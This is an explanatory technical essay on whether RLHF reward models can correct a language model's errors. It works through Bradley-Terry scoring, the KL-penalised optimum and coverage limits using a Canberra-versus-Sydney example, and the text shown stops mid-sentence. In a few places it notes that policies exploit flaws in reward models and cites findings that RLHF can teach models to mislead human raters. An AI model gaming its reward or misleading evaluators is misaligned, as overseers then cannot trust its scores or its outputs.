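# Whether a reward model can correct a base policy's errors or only share them

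## What are a base policy and a reward model, and what would it mean to correct an error?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a numerical score, meant to predict how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can use the score to pick the best of several answers, or they can train the language model further to produce answers that score higher. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments, because people could not rate the millions of answers that a training run can produce.

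Developers often build the reward model from the same language model it will later score, or from a closely related one, so the two may make mistakes on the same questions. Training on the reward model's scores can correct the language model if the right answer scores higher than a common wrong one, but it makes the mistake more frequent if the wrong answer scores higher.

### The base policy

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and adds it to the text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, and most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue training with the same objective on a much smaller set of prompts with good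 answers, so that the model answers questions instead of continuing the text. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook on these methods, a prompt asks for the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned one replies "Paris".

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. Here the action is a whole answer, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base policy is the language model before any training on rewards, treated as a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" to mean the model after both pretraining and fine-tuning, though many engineers use the word only for the pretrained model.

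A policy in this sense assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people believe it is Sydney. Asked for the capital, an imaginary policy might reply "Sydney" 70% of the time, "Canberra" 25% and "Melbourne" 5%. Today's leading models answer this question correctly, but I use it here because the misconception is familiar and the answer is one word.

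### How developers make a reward model

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe the standard way to build a reward model in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. They copy the fine-tuned language model and replace its output layer, which produces a probability for each possible next token, with a layer of random weights that produces one number. The copy takes the prompt and answer together as input, and the score is the number it computes at the token that marks the end of the answer.

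The new layer is tiny. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, for which a score layer needs about 1,280 weights. The rest of the reward model was initially the same network as the policy.

Training then adjusts the reward model on comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt x and two answers, and marks one of them, A, as better than the other, B. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a prediction of that choice:

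P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the loss −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), averaged over the labelled pairs. The loss is about 0.13 when the labeller's choice leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have most of the influence on training.

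The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss rewards agreement with the labeller, whether or not the labeller is right.

The true reward is the quality we actually want. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a reward model that reflects users' preferences perfectly a gold reward and a learned, imperfect one a proxy. The reward error for an answer is the reward model's score minus the true reward. Shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount has no effect, so reward error matters only when it differs between those answers.

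### Two uses of the score

Best-of-N is the simpler method. The system draws N answers from the policy, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters directly. It starts from a copy of the base policy. At each step the copy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the parameters so that answers with better-than-average scores become more probable and the others less. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtract a charge from each answer's score:

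R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. If training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the penalty for that answer is β log 10, or about 2.3β.

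The penalty is there partly because the reward model may have learned only from comparisons between the base policy's answers, and its scores are less reliable the further new answers are from those. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The optimum of this trade-off between score and distance has an exact formula. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both work on answers that the policy itself has written.

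### Three kinds of policy error

So it matters how a policy is wrong. The table shows three imaginary policies that sometimes or always fail on the question about Australia.

| Kind of error | Chance that one reply is "Canberra" | Most frequent reply | Chance that 16 replies include "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answer | 60% | Canberra | over 99.9% |
| Wrong favourite | 25% | Sydney | 99% |
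| Missing answer | 0.001% | Sydney | 0.016% |

Correcting an unreliable answer means making it dependable. This can be done without a reward model by sampling many replies and keeping the most frequent answer, which is called majority voting. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in the limit of many samples, the right answer beats a wrong one in the vote if the policy gives it the higher probability, and loses if the policy gives it the lower. When only two answers are possible, the right one wins if its probability is above one half and loses if it is below, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A reward model can thus remove this kind of error just by giving its top score to the answer the policy produces most often. This improvement is often valuable, but it is not evidence that the reward model contains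 any knowledge the policy lacks.

When the policy's most probable answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy. The policy in the table goes from 25% right to almost never right. Correcting this error means reversing the order of two answers, so that "Canberra" becomes more probable than "Sydney". A set of 16 replies includes the right answer 99% of the time, so success depends mainly on whether the reward model scores it highest.

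Ma and Zhang (2026) state in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* that a method that only selects among sampled answers cannot correct a wrong majority vote when the right answer is absent from the sample. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because an answer that the policy never writes never gets a score. The KL penalty also makes rare answers harder to promote. Raising "Canberra" from 0.001% to 50% incurs a penalty of about 10.8β on that answer, compared with 0.7β for a policy that starts at 25%. Correcting the error in this case means getting the right answer into the policy's distribution, which developers can do by fine-tuning on examples that contain it. On problems with several steps, they can also reward sound intermediate steps, which may lead a policy to a solution it would almost never reach in one go.

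These kinds describe a policy on a particular prompt, and one language model will show all of them on different prompts. They are easiest to tell apart when replies end in a short answer that one can count. An essay or medical advice has no such answer, so one would have to apply the distinction to the separate claims in the text.

A reward model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang call this change a regression, and a change from a wrong answer to a right one a rescue. Over a set of questions, the gain in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. A reward model that causes as many regressions as rescues has therefore corrected nothing overall, even if every rescue is genuine.

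### Shared errors and complementary knowledge

The quality of the reward model shows when the policy's favourite answer is wrong. Suppose the policy is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra". If the reward model scores "Sydney" at least as high as "Canberra", the two models have a shared error, or blind spot. If it scores "Canberra" higher, it has complementary knowledge on this question, meaning that it ranks the right answer above the wrong one the policy prefers.

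With best-of-16 sampling from the policy that replies "Canberra" 25% of the time, a reward model that scores "Canberra" highest raises the share of right answers to 99%. If the reward model scores "Sydney" highest, "Canberra" can win only when none of the 16 replies is "Sydney", which happens less than once in a hundred million tries. Selecting with a reward model that shares the policy's misconception is therefore worse than using the policy alone, which is right a quarter of the time.

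Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the word "verifier" for a reward model that scores right answers above wrong ones. A reward model has complementary knowledge when it ranks answers correctly where the policy has the order reversed. Because this depends on both models, a reward model might have a lot of complementary knowledge relative to a weak policy and none relative to a strong one. High overall accuracy could come entirely from questions that the policy already gets right.

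Ziegler and colleagues started their policy and reward model from the same language model, and Huang and colleagues start both from the same fine-tuned model. If pretraining has given the policy a strong link between "capital of Australia" and "Sydney", the reward model starts with that link too, since it inherits nearly all its parameters from the same source. Why, then, would the reward model be right where the policy is wrong?

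The comparisons are the most obvious source of a correction, because they are the main thing the reward model gets and the base policy does not. But there are few of them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, according to the RLHF Book. Few reward models will be trained on a comparison about the capital of Australia, and if one is, the labeller may wrongly believe the capital is Sydney. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list common misconceptions among the things that can lower the quality of labels. They add that mistakes can be correlated across labellers, in which case more labellers would not average them out.

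A reward model's advantage could also come from its task, since it reads a finished answer while a policy has to produce one. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as taking advantage of the fact that good behaviour is easier to recognise than to demonstrate. That is plausible for a long proof or a computer program, where a reader can check each step, but much less so for a bare fact, because reading the word "Canberra" doesn't help someone who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney.

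### Written judgements and programmatic checkers

*RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which end in a layer that produces a single number, and generative ones, which write out a judgement in ordinary language. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction and lists the opacity of a single number among the weaknesses of the discriminative design. In the simplest generative version, a developer gives an existing language model instructions, a question and two answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict. This can be done without new labels, in which case any complementary knowledge must come from the judging model itself or from the instructions.

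*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) is the extreme case, with one set of parameters that both writes and scores the answers. Training can then raise the measured reward either by improving the answers or by making the scoring more lenient.

Programs that check answers are at the other end. They compare a mathematical result with a reference or run code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, so developers combine programs with reward models. The training of the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) pairs each checkable prompt with its own verifier. For other prompts, it uses a generative reward model that compares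 each answer with a fixed reference and converts the result into a Bradley-Terry win rate.

A programmatic checker is useful here mainly for comparison, because it has no pretraining and so cannot have picked up a misconception from the text that shaped the policy. Given the right reference answer, it marks "Canberra" correct and "Sydney" wrong, however often the policy answers "Sydney". But it cannot help if no reply in the batch is correct. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers that score above average, and in that case every reply scores zero, so there is no answer to favour.

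## Under what condition does a reward model improve a policy?

Training on a reward model's scores shifts probability from some answers to others. This improves the policy if the answers that gain probability are better, on average, than the ones that lose it. That condition is nearly true by definition, but when training includes a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the training objective has an exact formula, which we can use to calculate the condition.

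### The optimal policy

Fix one prompt, and let y stand for an answer. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average score r(y) that the reward model gives to the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence from the base policy π₀, and λ is the size of the penalty, written β in the previous section.

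*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a term μ(Σ π(y) − 1) and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − λ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials then yields the optimal policy π*:

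π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/λ )

The optimal policy is the base policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/λ), then divided by Z so that the results add up to 1. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/λ) over the base policy's answers. A constant added to every score cancels out, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this is the only maximum. For any policy q, J(q) = λ(log Z − KL(q‖π*)). Log Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise. The proof also covers a neural network that cannot represent π* exactly, because maximising J brings the policy as close to π* in KL divergence as the network allows.

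Practical methods vary in how closely they match the formula. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, came close to the highest average score that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. PPO fell well short even after an extensive search for good settings. So did GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The formula therefore describes best-of-N rather well, but reinforcement learning falls short of it.

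Suppose a policy is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 60% and "Auckland", which is in New Zealand, 10%. Reward model A scores these answers 2, 0 and 0. At λ = 1 the multipliers are e² ≈ 7.39, 1 and 1. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by these gives 2.22, 0.60 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.92, gives new probabilities of 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03. Training to the optimum would therefore raise the share of right answers from 30% to 76%.

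### The gain in true reward is a covariance

Model A is obviously helpful. For the general case, write w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ) / Z for the factor by which training multiplies the probability of answer y, and r*(y) for the true reward. The average true reward under π* is then the average of w(y) r*(y) under the base policy. The average of w alone under the base policy is exactly 1, because Z is the average of the exponentials. Hence, with E₀ for an average over the base policy's answers,

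gain in true reward = E₀[w r*] − E₀[r*] = E₀[w r*] − E₀[w] E₀[r*] = Cov₀(r*, w)

This is the covariance identity of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The reward model improves the policy on a prompt when the covariance is positive, meaning that the better answers among those the base policy actually gives tend to get larger multipliers. If the worse answers tend to get them, the covariance is negative and training makes the policy worse. Over many prompts, the gain is the average of these covariances, so gains on some prompts can hide losses on others.

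When the true reward is 1 for the one right answer and 0 for every wrong answer, the identity reduces to a gain of p(w − 1), where p is the base policy's probability of giving the right answer and w is that answer's multiplier. Training helps exactly when exp(r/λ) for the right answer is larger than Z, the average of exp(r/λ) over the base policy's answers. For model A, the multiplier is 7.39 / 2.92 = 2.53, so the gain is 0.3 × 1.53 = 0.46, which raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.76.

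The sign of this covariance shows whether a reward model can correct a policy, because the covariance weights each answer by how often the base policy gives it. A high score for a mistake the policy rarely makes hardly changes the average score. When the reward model shares the policy's error, giving a high score to the policy's most common mistake, the average rises much more and the right answer can easily score below it.

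It also follows from the identity that a rising reward-model score is not evidence that the policy has improved. If the reward model's own score r replaces the true reward, the gain becomes the covariance between r and an increasing function of r, which is never negative. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this gain equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the base and the optimal policy. The optimal policy therefore has a higher average score than the base policy however good or bad the reward model is, unless it scores every answer alike.

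Everything in the identity is an average over the base policy's answers, so one can estimate the gain before training and use the estimate to test the reward model.

### Four reward models for one policy

The table applies three more reward models to the same policy. Model B shares the policy's error about Sydney. Model C gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score. Model D ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" but wrongly gives "Auckland" a high score. The probability of "Canberra" starts at 0.30, and the last four columns show its value under the optimal policy.

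| Reward model | Scores for Canberra, Sydney, Auckland | λ = 4 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 2, 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1 |
| B: shares the misconception | 2, 4, 0 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C: cannot tell the two apart | 2, 2, 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D: has its own flaw | 2, 0, 4 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |

Model B makes the policy worse at every penalty. At λ = 1, the average score it gives the policy's answers rises from 3.00 to 3.86 while the share of right answers falls from 30% to 6%, so someone watching only the score would think training was going well.

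Developers often measure a reward model by the share of right-versus-wrong pairs that it ranks correctly. The two pairs here are Canberra against Sydney and Canberra against Auckland. B ranks only the Auckland pair correctly and D only the Sydney pair, so each has an accuracy of 50%. Yet at λ = 4, B lowers the share of right answers to 22%, while D raises it to 36%.

The difference comes entirely from the base policy. B is wrong about an answer that the policy gives 60% of the time, while D is wrong about one that it gives 10% of the time. The two reward models are equally accurate when all pairs count equally, but if each pair is weighted by the probability of its wrong answer, B's accuracy is 14% and D's is 86%. When the penalty is strong (large λ), exp(r/λ) is approximately 1 + r/λ, and the gain is approximately the covariance between the true reward and the raw score, divided by λ, which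 is −0.30/λ for B and +0.30/λ for D.

The result would also reverse with a different policy. If the policy answered "Auckland" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, model B would raise the share of right answers to 36% at λ = 4, as D does for the original policy. We therefore can't tell which effect a reward model will have by examining it alone.

Model D's advantage disappears as λ falls, because the multiplier for "Auckland" grows as exp(4/λ) and the one for "Canberra" only as exp(2/λ). The share of right answers peaks at 38% when λ is about 2.2, falls back to 30% when λ is about 1.1, and then goes to zero. With very little penalty, the policy almost always gives the highest-scoring answer, which for D is "Auckland". A reward model can thus have complementary knowledge about the policy's main mistake and still make the policy worse, if the penalty is small enough for training to favor a rare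 wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the loss that reward error can cause, and their bound loosens as the penalty shrinks.

A reward model can raise accuracy even without complementary knowledge. Suppose a fifth reward model scores "Canberra" 2, "Sydney" 2.1 and "Auckland" 0. At λ = 1 the share of right answers rises slightly, to 31%, because "Canberra" and "Sydney" take probability from "Auckland". Below a λ of about 0.7, the share falls below the base policy's. Correcting the misconception is harder than raising average accuracy, and depends on the difference between the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney".

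### Equal scores leave the odds where they were

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( π₀(y) / π₀(y′) ) × exp( ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / λ )

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds between the answers stay the same as in the base policy. This is the filter result. With Model C, for example, the optimal policy gives "Sydney" twice as often as "Canberra" at every λ, just as the base policy does. Training can only remove "Auckland", which leaves "Canberra" with at most a third of the probability.

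Checkers that only accept or reject answers routinely give different answers the same score. Dymetman proves that, as the penalty goes to zero, the optimal policy for such a checker becomes the base policy restricted to accepted answers. Suppose five answers have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the checker accepts the first three. In the limit, the probabilities of the accepted answers double to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their proportions the same, and the probabilities of the other two fall to 0.

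If a checker accepts some wrong answers along with the right one, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore the same at the optimum as before training. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as the baseline for studying faulty checkers, and shows that real training, which updates parameters shared across prompts, departs from it.

The filter result makes large improvements in accuracy hard to interpret. If model C is applied to a policy that says "Auckland" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "Sydney" 10%, the share of right answers climbs from 30% towards 75% as the penalty shrinks, although C contains no information on whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney. C only has to score "Auckland" below the other two answers, which does complement the policy but corrects a different mistake from confusing Sydney with Canberra.

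The ratio also implies that the right answer becomes more probable than a wrong one only if its score is higher by more than λ log( π₀(wrong) / π₀(right) ). If the base policy gives the wrong answer twice as often as the right one, the required lead is 0.69λ, or 2.8 at λ = 4. Model A gives "Canberra" a lead of only 2, so at λ = 4 "Sydney" remains the most frequent answer, at 50% against 41%, even though the reward model ranks the two correctly.

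### Answers the policy almost never gives

If the base policy gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and a misconception 60%, the reward model must score the right answer about 13λ higher than the misconception for the right answer to become more likely. In theory, a large enough score difference or a small enough λ can meet this condition, but in practice the right answer must first appear in the samples.

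*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses response coverage to measure how many draws it takes for a policy to produce a best answer. If the policy gives a best answer with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/p. Coverage is the average of 1/p over prompts, so lower is better. If the best answer is "Canberra" and the policy gives it with probability 30%, it takes 3.3 draws on average; at 0.001%, it takes 100,000. The chance that none of the N samples in best-of-N is a best answer is (1 − p)^N.

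Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a cleverer algorithm cannot get around this, at least for a simplified class of policies and for algorithms that use the language model by drawing samples from it. The number of samples must be at least on the order of the largest factor by which π* raises any answer's probability, or of exp(R/λ) if that is smaller, where R is the maximum reward. (The bound includes exp(R/λ) because the penalty prevents any larger increase.) Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need a reward, but it does not reduce the computation needed to find good answers.

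*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a test in which a language model had to press three coloured buttons in the right order. There were 18 possible sequences, and the model got a reward only for completing the right one. Before training, it nearly always chose one of two sequences. When one of those was right, its success rate rose from 60% to 100% after eight updates of GRPO. When the right sequence was one it did not try, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. An agent that worked through the list would have needed at most 18 attempts. The successful run used smaller groups, of 16 attempts, so group size cannot explain the failure.

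*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key it is better to switch. The paper controlled how often the training games showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Instead, reinforcement learning reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

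Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, which can be calculated from the base model before training. With about 10 such groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned on the original budget. Whether a switch is too rare to learn therefore depends partly on the budget, although one ten times rarer still would need about 40 times the original budget for a 50% chance.

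The same experiment shows that the limit applies to skills as well as to single answers. Runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine chests and obstacles in the test. In one run, the switch probability rose by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where the model had never tried the alternative tool, because success elsewhere had reinforced a general habit. This may help explain an apparent counterexample in *PRISM* (2026), where an eight-billion-parameter model gradually learned to solve programming problems on which it had initially failed all 16 attempts. However, 16 failures are weak evidence that the model could not already solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Habits learned on other questions probably help much less with recalling a bare fact, such as the name of a capital.

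A policy that starts with good coverage can also lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the base policy gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, yet basic policy-gradient training first makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises at every step. A KL penalty towards the base policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement also allows the initial decline. They show that repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest version avoids the problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports a similar loss in mathematics. After ordinary GRPO training, the model could no longer solve some problems that the base model solved occasionally. Zhou's explanation is that rare right answers can vanish before training has sampled them often enough to reinforce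 them.

### When an exact checker adds little

All these experiments used exact rewards, so poor scoring cannot explain the failures. The same is true of *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), which measures what reinforcement learning adds once a model has already learned from good examples. Sagtani and Garg built tasks in diagnosing faulty AI training jobs, with a program that marks each answer and gives partial credit. A three-billion-parameter model started with an average score of 0.309 on the hard tasks. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct examples raised the score to 0.828, and then 60 steps of GRPO with the exact checker raised it to 0.830.

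On the two groups of hard tasks chosen in advance for the main comparison, the gain was 0.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On tasks of a somewhat different form, it was 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68). The gains could have been much larger, because the fine-tuned model was still losing about 17 points on the hard tasks and 15 on the others.

Sagtani and Garg found that, among the tasks the fine-tuned model had not mastered, three separate attempts got identical scores on 95 of 160 hard tasks and 89 of 163 others. The model seemed to miss the same part of the problem in the same way each time. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so a group with identical scores has no effect, even when the checker correctly marks every attempt as incomplete. In the covariance identity, w is then the same for every answer in the sample, so the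 sample covariance is zero.

Sagtani and Garg present this explanation as a hypothesis. The same 60 steps improved the original, unfine-tuned model by only 1.6 of a possible 69 points on the hard tasks, so a short run with a low learning rate might have achieved little anyway. Three identical scores are also far from enough to show that a better answer has almost no probability, and with partial credit, different mistakes can earn the same score. The study covers one small model, one training seed and one type of task.

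Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a model to operate simple web pages. On 11 tasks that the model had largely mastered, none of 18 GRPO configurations produced a credible gain. They then chose ten tasks on which the model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. With the same checker and training method, the success rate rose from 20% to 42%. One of these tasks, drawing a line, resembles the wrong favourite described in the previous section, because the model never succeeded with its most probable actions but did more than half the time when it sampled.

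When a policy lacks the right behaviour, developers have to supply it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each mathematics problem in a set to find those a model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. *POPE* (2026) provides only the opening lines of a known solution, which the model continues during training. What the model learned this way carried over to the same problems without the opening lines. In both methods, the reward reinforces the new solutions, but the knowledge of how to begin comes from the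 full or partial solutions that developers supply.

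## What can a reward model learn from its labels, and which of the labellers' errors does it pass on?

Developers can give a policy knowledge it lacks by supplying solutions, as in the experiments just described, or labels, which are judgements about which answers are right or better. Labels usually cost less than solutions, because a labeller only judges answers that a model has already written. But the reward model learns to predict the labels, so it can learn the labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge.

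### Human preferences

How much a mistake matters depends on how many labellers make it. Suppose a reward model trains on many comparisons between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and a fraction q of the labellers choose "Canberra". The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability of that choice equals q, which happens when

r(Canberra) − r(Sydney) = log( q / (1 − q) )

If 70% of labellers choose "Canberra", it leads "Sydney" by 0.85 points, but if only 30% do, it trails by the same amount, and collecting more labels doesn't change this. Mistakes that a minority makes shrink the right answer's lead without reversing it. The shrinkage still matters, because a lead of 0.85 overturns a policy's two-to-one preference for "Sydney" only if λ is below about 1.2.

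Human comparisons are most useful for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as whether a summary is clear, and least useful where judging takes more time or expertise than the labeller has. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. If most labellers make these mistakes, the reward model will learn them as if they were correct judgements.

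### Reference answers and proof checkers

An accurate reference answer can correct a misconception no matter how many people hold it. But it gives no information about other prompts, and a program that compares answers with the reference may mark a correct answer wrong if it is written in an unfamiliar form.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's model o3 about whether an answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of these cases. The checker's errors also affected training. With Math-Verify as the reward, a small model's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 39.6% when the training problems had simple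 answers, but only to 35.7% when the answers were complex. When a language model compared the answers with the references instead, training on the complex problems raised the score to 43.2%, so those problems were not too hard to learn from.

Comparing final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked, so a lucky guess earns the full reward. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. But someone must first translate the problem into the checker's language, and the checker cannot detect whether the translation matches the intended problem. Software tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only the inputs that someone thought to test.

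### A stronger AI judge

A language model can judge answers that no program can check, even without a reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues tested how much this helps Qwen3-1.7B, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Their main judge was Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

They first trained the judge, Qwen3-32B. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and a still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer right or wrong. The judge then wrote judgements that each ended in a score, and received a reward whenever the score matched the mark. This training used 18,774 examples, balanced between right and wrong answers. Next, they trained the policy on 3,000 problems with the judge's scores as the only reward. The judge had no reference answers at this stage.

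The table compares this judge with others that scored the same policy on the same problems. The mathematics column is the average over the five competitions. The physics problems test whether the improvement carries over to a subject not used in training.

| Judge | Answers used to train the judge | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 35.7% | 15.7% |
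| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The policy's own | 37.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B's | 41.1% | |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B's | 40.4% | |
| Qwen3-32B | The policy's own | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 41.3% | 16.4% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge must be considerably more capable than the policy. The table only partly supports this. Replacing the untrained 1.7B judge with the untrained 32B one raised the mathematics score by three points, but the 120B judge did no better than the 32B one. The policy also gained 3.6 points with an untrained copy of itself as the judge, nearly half the 8.2 points it gained with the best judge. The capability gap mattered more clearly when the judge was trained. Training made Qwen3-32B about ten percentage points more accurate at judging held-out answers but hardly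 improved Qwen3-1.7B, and the policy did slightly worse with the trained 1.7B judge than with the untrained one.

The source of the answers used to train the judge also mattered. Training Qwen3-32B on another model's answers made it better at judging that model, but the policy scored lower than it did with the untrained judge. This may be because, by the covariance identity, it matters most whether the judge detects the policy's own frequent mistakes, and another model may make different ones.

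These averages have no error margins, and competitions such as the American AIME have only 30 problems a year, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The eight-point gap between the starting policy and the best result is much less likely to be chance.

The same study gives reason not to equate the judge's accuracy with the policy's improvement. Access to reference answers made the untrained Qwen3-32B 16 points more accurate as a judge, but the policy scored 43.2% with a trained judge that had references and 43.4% with a trained judge that had none. The policy's physics score was slightly higher with references, at 19.4%.

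An AI judge of this kind cannot correct an error that its labeller makes consistently, because its training rewards agreement with the labeller. The policy ended up with a better score under the trained 32B judge than under GPT-OSS-120B, which had supplied the labels. This is weak evidence that a model can surpass its labeller, because GPT-OSS-120B probably had reference answers when it labelled the training examples but had none when it served as the judge.

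### When the labeller is the weaker model

Stronger evidence comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. A small language model played the part of the people. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on these imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, and measured

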